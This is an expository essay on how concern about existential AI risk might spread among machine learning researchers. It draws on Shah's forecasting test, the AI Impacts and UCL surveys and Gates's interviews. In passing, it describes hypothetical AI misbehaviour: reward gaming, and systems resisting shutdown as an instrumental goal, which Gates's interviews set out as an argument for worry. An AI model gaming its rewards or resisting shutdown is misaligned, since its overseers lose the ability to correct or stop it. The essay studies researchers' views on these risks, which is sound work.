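# What It Would Take to Make AI Risk a Shared Concern Among Machine Learning Researchers

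## What field-wide concern means and who makes up the field

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer systems learn from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. It underlies chatbots, image generators and coding agents. Several companies that build such systems aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Some researchers argue that AI this advanced could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the narrow sense, "AI risk" refers only to that danger, and not to bias, fraud, unemployment or other harms from AI. The central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

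The machine learning (ML) research community consists of the people in universities, companies and government who do or publish ML research. They disagree about AI risk, and how that disagreement might end depends partly on evidence and partly on how scientists in a field change their minds. Other fields have had comparable disputes, some over dangers that proved real and some over dangers that later looked exaggerated. Even if most researchers in a field come to agree that a danger is real, they may be mistaken.

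### Believing, ranking and acting

A researcher can believe that AI risk is real but consider other problems more urgent, or consider it the most urgent problem and still not change their own work. Discussions of what "the field thinks" often conflate believing in the risk, prioritising it and acting on it, although the number of researchers who do each can differ widely. In a forecasting competition that the research organisation Ought held in July 2020, one participant cited a survey of people who had published at two leading ML conferences in 2015. Asked about an argument for AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 70% said it pointed to an at least moderately important problem, but only 8.4% thought work on that problem was more valuable than work on other problems in the field.

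The wording of a survey question determines which kind of concern it measures. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents for the one thing that worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. This measures how respondents rank their worries, so the 3% excludes anyone who takes extinction seriously but worries more about disinformation. Action is even harder to measure with a questionnaire, because the evidence for it is in the problems people choose to work on, the employers they leave and the projects they turn down.

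The technical term "field-wide concern" means that at least half of a field understands a risk and thinks it must be solved before work goes further. This requires more than believing the risk exists, because it sets a condition on future work, but it doesn't require researchers to change what they do today.

### Shah's test

The definition generalises a test that Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote for the competition at Ought. Shah imagined talking every year to 2,000 leading researchers: the 1,000 in industry with the highest salaries and the 1,000 in academia with the most citations. He would draw out what they already believed about safety, without explaining it to them. After each conversation he would answer three yes-or-no questions.

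1. Is this person's work related to AGI? (Work on AGI safety counts.)
2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of those concerns is still unsolved, and that we should not build superintelligent AGI until we solve it?

The score is a fraction:

*f* = (researchers with three yeses) ÷ (researchers with a yes to question 1)

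The field passes in the first year in which *f* reaches 0.5. The denominator includes people who do not understand the concerns, so majority agreement among those who do may not be enough. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 do AGI-related work, that 700 of those understand the concerns, and that 560 of the 700 agree. Then *f* is 560 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.47, and the field fails even though four in five of those who understand the concerns accept them. One commenter initially used the wrong denominator, going through the 20 most cited AI researchers and guessing that seven of the nine relevant ones would agree. After noticing the mistake, the commenter cut the estimate for the whole population to between a quarter and a third.

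In 2020, Shah also named three ideas he would look for as signs of understanding: reward gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in how its designers measure success; instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off; and the difficulty of getting a machine to learn what people value. He left out inner alignment, the worry that training may produce a system whose goals differ from the one it was trained on, because safety researchers had not agreed on its importance.

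Shah and several commenters expected the second question to lower the number more than the third. A member of Ought's staff guessed that a researcher new to the subject could learn enough in 30 minutes of reading. Shah thought it might take an hour, but added that the person would first need a reason to start and then have to find the right sources in a field with "a thousand blog posts". On this account, the hard part of persuading busy researchers is getting their attention.

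On the third question, as one commenter pointed out, almost any researcher can decide that their own work does not amount to building superintelligent AGI and then readily agree that safety comes first, "since that can always mean later". Shah replied that he had in mind something like finishing the last phase of training on a working AGI. On that reading, a researcher can pass the test without changing their current work. A majority on Shah's measure would therefore show belief and a conditional commitment, but not whether anyone would keep that commitment when it became difficult.

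### Whose opinion counts

Shah chose the question because he thought any realistic plan for deploying advanced AI safely depends on prestigious researchers agreeing about the risk. Safer methods may cost more or perform worse, a penalty called the alignment tax. A company will accept this penalty only if its decision-makers think it necessary, and Shah expected them to take their view from the company's senior researchers. Similarly, a government considering regulation will probably defer to eminent experts. Shah allowed that agreement among AGI researchers alone might be enough, since a company that knows it can build AGI will probably ignore people who say it cannot.

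One objection is that a few executives make the decisions, whatever the wider field thinks. Epoch AI's dataset *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to a handful of companies and laboratories. Inside them, too, control can rest with a few people. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a public share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees will receive shares that vote only on limited matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. O’Donovan and colleagues assumed in their survey that researchers have some power over the direction of AI, but conceded that private capital and national security may matter more.

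The objection is strongest against the idea that a majority of all ML researchers could stop or redirect a company by disapproving. It is weaker against Shah's argument, which depends on whose advice leaders take rather than on researchers having a vote. Share classes are a poor guide to that kind of influence. Still, if the objection is even half right, the opinions of a few hundred senior people inside the leading companies matter far out of proportion to their number, and an effort that persuaded university researchers but not these people would do little for safety. Academics' opinions would then matter mainly through their influence on governments.

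### Shah's forecast

Shah wrote down his first forecast in about 30 minutes. He expected a warning shot, a visible event short of catastrophe that makes a predicted danger easier to believe. He thought an excellent paper, or a series of papers and events, might have the same effect. He expected concern to rise first among influential researchers and then spread through the rest of the field over 1 to 10 years. His median estimate for AI with roughly human-level reasoning was 20 years away, with warning shots a few years earlier. He therefore put his median for majority agreement at about 20 years as well, or around 2040.

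That median assumes that the majority eventually forms. Shah gave a 10% chance that there would be no significant warning shot before superintelligent AI, and a 15% chance that researchers would fail to respond or take forever to do so. He gave another 10% to delays beyond 2100 and cases such as the disappearance of the safety community. These add up to 35% for "after 2100 or never". He put another 35% on the first 20 years and 30% on the rest of the century, so his overall forecast does not reach even odds until some time after 2040.

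After reading the comments, Shah raised the chance that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the chance of "after 2100 or never" to 40%. Others gave very different estimates for the first figure, including the Ought staff member who had estimated the reading time, who put it at 25%. People who followed the subject closely disagreed even about the state of opinion at the time, which is a reason to be cautious about the dates they predicted.

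One commenter tried to use a base rate instead of judgement. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have not happened yet, gives (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance that something absent for *n* years will stay absent for *m* more. The commenter counted from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, a usual starting date for AI research. With *n* = 64, the rule gives a chance of about 24% that a majority forms within 20 years. Shah thought it was as reasonable to count from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made what Shah saw as the first real attempt to address the AI community. With *n* = 6, the chance is about 74%. The result depends so heavily on the starting date that the rule is little help in estimating when a majority will form.

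Another commenter thought that a cascade of belief could bring a shift sooner and more abruptly than Shah expected, and cited the closing of offices early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence had been available for a while, but the commenter argued that offices closed once fear spread and people began to expect disapproval if they didn't conform. Shah agreed, and said that he too had been imagining compelling demonstrations more than reasoned debate, possibly ones with little connection to the real grounds for worry. But he still expected consensus to take time to build. A cascade also might not satisfy his own test, since someone who agrees because colleagues agree may well fail the second question.

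Concern also varies by subfield. Ethan Perez, whose entry came closest to Shah's revised forecast, observed that researchers who worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, tended to be more concerned. Reward gaming is easy to demonstrate in reinforcement learning. Among researchers in natural language processing, who mostly trained systems on text, Perez found almost no understanding of the concerns, and in a list of the 100 most cited he recognised one person who was probably sympathetic. He proposed shifting the whole forecast five years later. Shah accepted the point only for the near term, because he expected safety arguments to reach the right subfields as it became clearer which ones led towards AGI. The boundary between the two subfields has blurred since 2020, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models,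 but a demonstration that alarms researchers in one subfield may still seem irrelevant to those in another.

Shah had two examples of rapid spread, fewer than he would like: the influence of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and how quickly fairness and bias became mainstream subjects. His forecast is best read as a hypothesis that other cases can test. It would look weak if fields often changed their views without a striking event or paper beforehand, or if most of the field often had not changed its views a decade after a striking event.

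### How many people are in the field

The size of the task depends heavily on who counts as part of the field. Shah's 2,000 are an elite. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London counted far more broadly. They collected 43,325 articles on AI, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and 23 February 2024, and found 165,226 different authors. This total includes scientists who apply AI tools in other disciplines and social scientists who study AI, but it misses company researchers who do not publish. A majority would be at most 1,000 people in Shah's group and about 82,600 in the arXiv group.

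Attendance at the three main general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, gives a middle figure. NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2025) reports about 26,400 registrations for its most recent meeting, in 2025. General in-person registration for ICML sold out for the first time in July 2026, and ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 20,456 people in Seoul and 2,333 online on the opening day. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) records 9,954 participants, fewer than the year before.

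| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8,648 | 5,019 | 1,950 |
| 2020 (all online) | 22,823 | 10,806 | 5,600 |
| 2022 | 15,390 | 7,103 | 5,200 |
| 2024 | 19,756 | 9,095 | 6,533 |
| 2025 | about 26,400 | over 8,000 | 11,137 |
| 2026 | opens 6 December | 22,789 | 9,954 |

Adding the columns would count many people twice, and the attendees include entrepreneurs and engineers as well as researchers. Reviewers are a narrower group, since conferences ask them to judge technical work. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025 and ICLR had 21,674 in 2026, but an unknown number of people reviewed for both.

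The field is international, but sources differ on each country's share. About 24% of ICLR participants in 2026 came from the United States, 18% from China and 5% from the United Kingdom. Among respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues who named a country, 25% named the United States, 8% China and 11% the United Kingdom. That survey was in English only, and 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Both features limit what it can show about "most researchers", because an English-language questionnaire reaches Chinese researchers and company staff less well than it reaches British academics.

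Company researchers are the hardest to count. An early tally by Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, put OpenAI at 770 employees and Anthropic at 300. Epoch AI (2025) reported that by September 2025 each had thousands of full-time staff, though still far fewer than Google DeepMind. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* projects that in 2027 OpenAI will have 7,400 employees and Anthropic 14,000 if their workforces keep growing 1.7 and 3 times a year, respectively. These figures cover all employees, not just researchers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many OpenAI employees hold support roles, and that Google's count of AI staff may exclude equivalent roles. Epoch AI has also found that growth in job openings is concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. The three companies together probably employ thousands of researchers.

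### Four routes to a shift

Argument is the most direct route. Researchers read a paper or talk to someone, and change their minds because the reasons are good. Outreach, meaning direct attempts to explain a concern to researchers who do not yet share it, relies on this. If researchers have to be persuaded one at a time, the effort grows with the size of the audience, and it matters a great deal whether that audience is 2,000 people or 165,000. The size matters much less if researchers tend to adopt the views of influential colleagues.

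Institutions and money affect careers first. Field building is paid work to enlarge a research area through grants, courses, workshops, prizes and fellowships. It can create jobs and publications in a subject before most of the field thinks the subject is important. Opinion may change once respected people work on the subject, or the subject may remain a well-funded specialism that everyone else ignores. Two units help to compare these programmes. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, used to count staff who may be part-time. A quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a year of research weighted by the researcher's role and ability and by the work's relevance to safety.

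In Shah's forecast, concern spreads through striking events. These can reach many subfields at once without anyone funding them, but nobody can schedule them. Researchers also have to interpret each event. Those who already know the argument for AI risk may see a failure as the predicted problem, where others see an ordinary bug, so earlier outreach could matter even if it persuaded few people at the time.

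Generational replacement could change the field's views without anyone changing their mind. Planck's principle, named after the physicist Max Planck, is the claim that new ideas win because their opponents die or retire, not because they are persuaded. In most sciences that would take decades, but machine learning has grown so fast that newcomers can outnumber established researchers who are still in mid-career. Even if all 3,852 people who attended NeurIPS in 2015 had come back in 2025, they would have made up about 15% of those registered. One commenter at Ought thought younger researchers were more likely to be concerned about safety, which Shah said he had not considered. The commenter also noted that the most cited and best paid researchers in ten years may already be active, which is a difficulty for Shah's test.

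## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2026

In 2020, Shah and his commenters were mostly guessing at what researchers believed. Surveys provide firmer evidence, although none has included Shah's three questions. Several cover extinction, safety research and the pace of AI progress, and one organisation has repeated its questions for long enough to show a trend.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the first three surveys are public. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can explain few of the changes in the answers.

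### The AI Impacts surveys wave by wave

For the main question about harm, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of outcome to show how positive or negative they expected its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

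In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. About 49% wanted society to give safety research more priority. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. A participant in the competition at Ought cited this survey, which included a question about Russell's argument.

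For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (about 17%) replied. The median was again 5%. The mean was 14%, because some respondents gave much higher numbers, and 48% put the chance at 10% or more. The share who wanted safety research to have higher priority had risen to 69%, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only one year, to 2060.

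In 2022, AI Impacts also began asking about extinction itself, giving each version of the question to a different random group. One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another estimated the probability of the same outcome from a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, introduced in 2023, used the first group's wording but added "within the next 100 years".

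The 2023 wave was by far the largest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey was extended to researchers who had published in four more venues, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and that participants were offered $50. Invitations to 18,459 working email addresses drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% for the third time, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

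| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | six venues |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 69% | 70% |
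| Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

### Which numbers moved

The expected date of human-level AI changed the most. It barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in the 14 months between the last two waves, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. This counts against the idea that impressive new systems are enough to spread concern. It is a weaker test of Shah's forecast, which depended on a visible failure rather than a visible success.

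Concern about the worst outcomes fell after 2022 on some survey questions but not others. The drop from 48% to 38% is too large for sampling error to explain easily. The wider set of venues doesn't explain it either, since Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the rest. But the answers about extinction hardly changed. For the general version, the median was 5% in both years and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. For loss of control, the median stayed at 10% and the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%. On each of the three extinction questions in 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. Overall, there is stronger evidence that concern did not increase than that it fell.

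Support for safety research grew mostly before the recent surge in AI capabilities. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML in late 2019 and found that 68% wanted safety to have higher priority. This suggests that nearly all of the rise from 49% to 70% in the AI Impacts series happened between 2016 and 2019, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

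The growing support for safety research may also reflect concerns other than extinction. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do, and its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying policy. A respondent worried only about unreliable medical software could want more research of this kind. In 2023, some respondents saw a version of the definition that added work on bias as an example, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

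The same 2019 survey is one of the few that questioned some of the same researchers again. Zhang and colleagues contacted people who had answered in 2016 and compared their forecasts. In 2016 this group gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, and in 2019 by 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the change. The full 2019 sample gave even odds by 2060, almost the same date as in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it.

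In 2023, after reading a summary of Russell's argument, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Shah's test would be stricter, since he would not have given them a summary first.

### Why 5% and 3% can both be true

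The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. The team ran it from 20 June to 22 July 2024, analysed 4,260 responses and published the findings in March 2026. Existential risk was the greatest worry for 3.4% of respondents, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. More respondents named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%).

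The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. The 5% is the median probability that researchers gave, while the 3% is a share of researchers. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but 97 of them worry more about disinformation, which they can already see. The median would be 5%, and the share naming extinction would be 3%.

AI Impacts found a similar ordering when it asked about several dangers. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

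Anyone who ranked dangers by multiplying probability by harm would put a 5% chance of extinction above almost everything else. Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries that way, or aren't confident enough in the 5% estimate for it to affect their ranking, so the estimate is poor evidence that they will change what they work on.

The UCL survey split worries about loss of control, broadly understood, across several categories. Besides existential risk and alignment, the team had separate codes for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk and alignment included, the total is 12%. That is an upper limit, because the coders could give one answer up to three codes and some of these answers have little to do with extinction. At that limit, loss of control would be about as common a first worry as malicious use.

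Karanam, a member of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggested researchers were not concerned. That conclusion is stronger than a ranking of worries can support.

It is also easy to read too much into the figures on risks and benefits. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The corresponding figures for the public in a British government survey were 57% and 28%. Researchers are clearly more positive than the public, but someone can judge the benefits and risks to be equal and think both enormous. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

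Worry about extinction also depended on whether respondents expected AGI. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not agree. The latter group was much more likely to complain of hype. Outreach to researchers who doubt that AGI is possible may have to address that doubt before arguing that AGI is dangerous.

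### Support for slowing down

Field-wide concern also sets a condition on future work, and on that the surveys show much less agreement.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Of the 671 respondents asked why people worry about future AI risks, 55% attributed the concerns to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

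A later survey came closer to the question of conditions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Yet about 70% opposed halting AGI research until such systems could be fully controlled. Supporting a halt is a stronger commitment than Shah had in mind, since he would have counted people who wanted to delay only the last step. A halt may also have seemed pointless to many respondents, because 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

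In 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, surveyed researchers in natural language processing, a subfield in which Perez had found almost no concern. Among 327 who had published recently in the subfield, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreeing required only that they find such a catastrophe plausible, and the statement covers a military system that fails as well as one that escapes control, but agreement from more than a third still shows much more concern than Perez had found.

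Together, these surveys suggest that by 2025 most researchers accepted that safety was important and under-resourced, but only a minority wanted AI work to slow or stop because of it. None of the surveys tested whether researchers understood the concerns in Shah's sense.

### The dispute over method

Critics of the AI Impacts series have mostly attacked its framing, its self-selected respondents and the interests of its sponsors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* asked whether the 2023 results were skewed towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for them to describe risk in other terms.

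In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the main complaints. On probabilities, she argues that policy already rests on guesses about the future, so it is better to hear informed people's guesses than to leave them unstated. She adds that many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough answers refute that. Her arguments justify the claim that concern is widespread, but not much confidence in the figure of 5%.

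The answers are inconsistent in ways that give good reason to doubt their precision. The median for extinction through loss of control was 10%, twice the median for extinction through any advance in AI, even though the second category includes the first. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues report these effects and average over some of them.

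The forecasts are also not very consistent with each other. Grace and colleagues compared the answers on 32 narrower tasks that both the 2022 and 2023 surveys covered. In the 14 months between the surveys, the expected dates for these tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. Over the same period, the expected date for machines that can do every task moved earlier by 13 years.

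Another worry is that people say "5%" when they mean a far smaller probability. When Karger and colleagues (2023) gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Those are fair points, but the experiment still shows how unstable such estimates are.

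Self-selection is harder to rule out, because 85% of those invited in 2023 did not reply. Grace points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. If questions about extinction had put people off, more would have quit partway through. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result was not due to people who were already worried about AI.

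That last reply largely rebuts the charge that safety enthusiasts inflated the median, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest. An estimate someone gives only when asked may reflect an open mind more than a settled view, and people without settled views are easier to persuade in either direction.

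AI Impacts found that women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These two biases skew the results in opposite directions, and AI Impacts considers both small.

The two teams also disagree about the response rate of the UCL survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but both figures come from the same counts. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire (7.6%) and 5,318 completed it (5.3%), and 4,260 responses remained for analysis (4.3%). AI Impacts' figure of 15% for its own survey is also generous, because it includes anyone who entered any answer, but 14% reached the last question. Its completion rate was therefore more than twice that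 of the UCL survey. The $50 reward AI Impacts offered probably helped, as the UCL team offered no reward.

On sponsorship, O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace replies that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any one funder, and that it spent heavily on rewards to reduce bias. Outsiders can also check the analysis, since Tom Adamczewski has reworked the 2023 data with open-source code that anyone can run, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

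These points don't fully answer the more serious complaint, that an organisation's interests determine which questions it asks and which answers reach the headlines. But the UCL team has a position too, and presents its 3% as a "corrective" to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term and speculative risks. Each team asked the question most likely to reveal what it thought others had missed, and the results are more useful together than separately.

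### Surveys and panels since 2025

As of early December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have released its 2024 survey results, which its FAQ described as "coming soon" in October 2025. Researchers still rely on the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November, took its question word for word from that survey and asked AI systems instead of people.

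Panels of selected experts are more recent, but they measure something else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same experts repeatedly. The panel's median member expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". But the experts disagreed on details. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

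The most alarming results come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from many countries rated 24 risks in late 2025. If business continued as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These estimates sound far more pessimistic than a 5% chance of extinction over the long run because the threshold was much lower. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, so one severe cyberattack could qualify. The panel was made up of AI experts in a broad sense, rather than a sample of people who publish ML research.

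A newer survey suggests a larger shift in opinion. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% preferred slower progress, but the question was different and did not offer stopping as an answer. The new result would also be much weaker evidence of a shift if the survey mainly reached researchers already interested in safety rather than conference authors.

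No survey known to represent the whole field has been conducted since the warnings and incidents of 2026. The clearest test of whether those events changed researchers' views would be another AI Impacts survey with the same wording and venues. The unpublished 2024 answers can't show this, since respondents gave them two years earlier.

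## What conversations and debates do to researchers' views

An hour's conversation might change the mind of a researcher who has hardly thought about AI risk, and many in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had hardly thought about it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, had such conversations with 97 AI researchers.

### Gates's interviews

Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five were recommended informally and were generally more senior. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which covers 11 of the interviews, Gates describes recruiting people by cold email, paying them and talking to them over Zoom. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

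Gates asked when AGI would arrive, if ever, and then gave two arguments for worrying about it, one based on the alignment problem and the other on instrumental convergence, in particular an AI's incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers said whether they found each argument valid, and Gates discussed their reasons with them. Gates also asked many of them whether they would consider working on alignment.

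About 75% of interviewees said at some point in the interview that AGI would arrive eventually, and 22% thought it never would. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Opinion was split on both the alignment argument and the argument that AI systems might resist being switched off. Many of those who rejected the alignment argument expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, or testers to catch failures before release. Some said that people have alignment problems too, and thought this limited how bad the problem could be in machines. Others thought alignment did not need to be perfect. The most common replies to the argument about switching systems off were that nobody would design an objective that led a system to resist, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen interviewees were more worried about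 people misusing AI.

These objections call for different answers. A system that resisted shutdown without being designed to would be evidence against the reply about objectives. It would be weaker evidence against the belief that someone will fix the problem in time, which is a forecast about companies and governments. Many interviewees seemed to assume that one or the other had the problem under control. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes a similar attitude in the wider field, where researchers who do nothing about AGI are often not confident that it will go well but treat a good outcome as the default until they see overwhelming evidence against it. Someone who thinks this way can accept every step of the argument for AI risk and still leave the problem to others.

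Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About 51% (roughly 42 people) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (roughly 12 people) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

### What the follow-up can show

The follow-up questions were yes-or-no, so answers to the one about beliefs don't show which way those beliefs changed. A researcher who had become more worried would answer yes, but so would one who had only learned that alignment research exists, or who had thought about the argument for the first time and decided it was weak. The 51% is therefore closer to an upper bound on the share who became more concerned than to an estimate of it.

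Gates also had no comparison group. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, and some researchers might have changed their views that year without talking to Gates. To answer the question, they had to separate the effect of the interview from everything else they had seen and read, which people do badly.

People also tend to overstate how much a conversation or text has influenced them when someone asks. In Noah Wilson's pilot experiment on members of the public, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then reported that they were more concerned. A stricter method is to ask for a probability before and after. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of this kind, with about 570 participants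 in total. Each person read one of eleven arguments, including a control. In the first poll, many more people lowered their probability of extinction or disempowerment than raised it. The control argument, like all the others, scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was. Wilson used different people and different texts, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the outcome can depend on how the question is asked.

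Two other figures from the interviews depend on whom Gates chose to ask. When asked whether they had changed their mind on anything during the conversation, 24 of the 58 people who answered (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds, and made the question an explicit part of the interview only later on. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. Similarly, 13 of 55 people showed some interest in working on alignment, but Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible.

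The follow-up email does not have this problem, because it went to almost everyone and 95% replied. Even if the four who did not reply had all answered no, the share reporting a lasting effect would still be about 49%. These people were probably not all just being polite. Gates (2023) also found, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, that those who said during the interview that they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. An hour of conversation probably does affect what a substantial minority of researchers think, but we do not know how many of them it makes more concerned, or by how much.

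The figure for new actions is more surprising. None of the people who reported a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which Gates found strange. Those who did express interest almost always said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Researchers' comments about future work in the last ten minutes of a friendly conversation are apparently a poor guide to what they will do.

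### Which arguments researchers will listen to

Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, later ran a pilot study of reading materials. They showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers, drawn at random from authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021. The researchers rated each introduction on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

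A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley, ranked highest. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, then an ML researcher at New York University, ranked next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. The participants tended to dislike texts by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, although people already worried about AI risk often recommend both. In their comments, the participants asked for experimental evidence and for authors who did AI research themselves. They disliked philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

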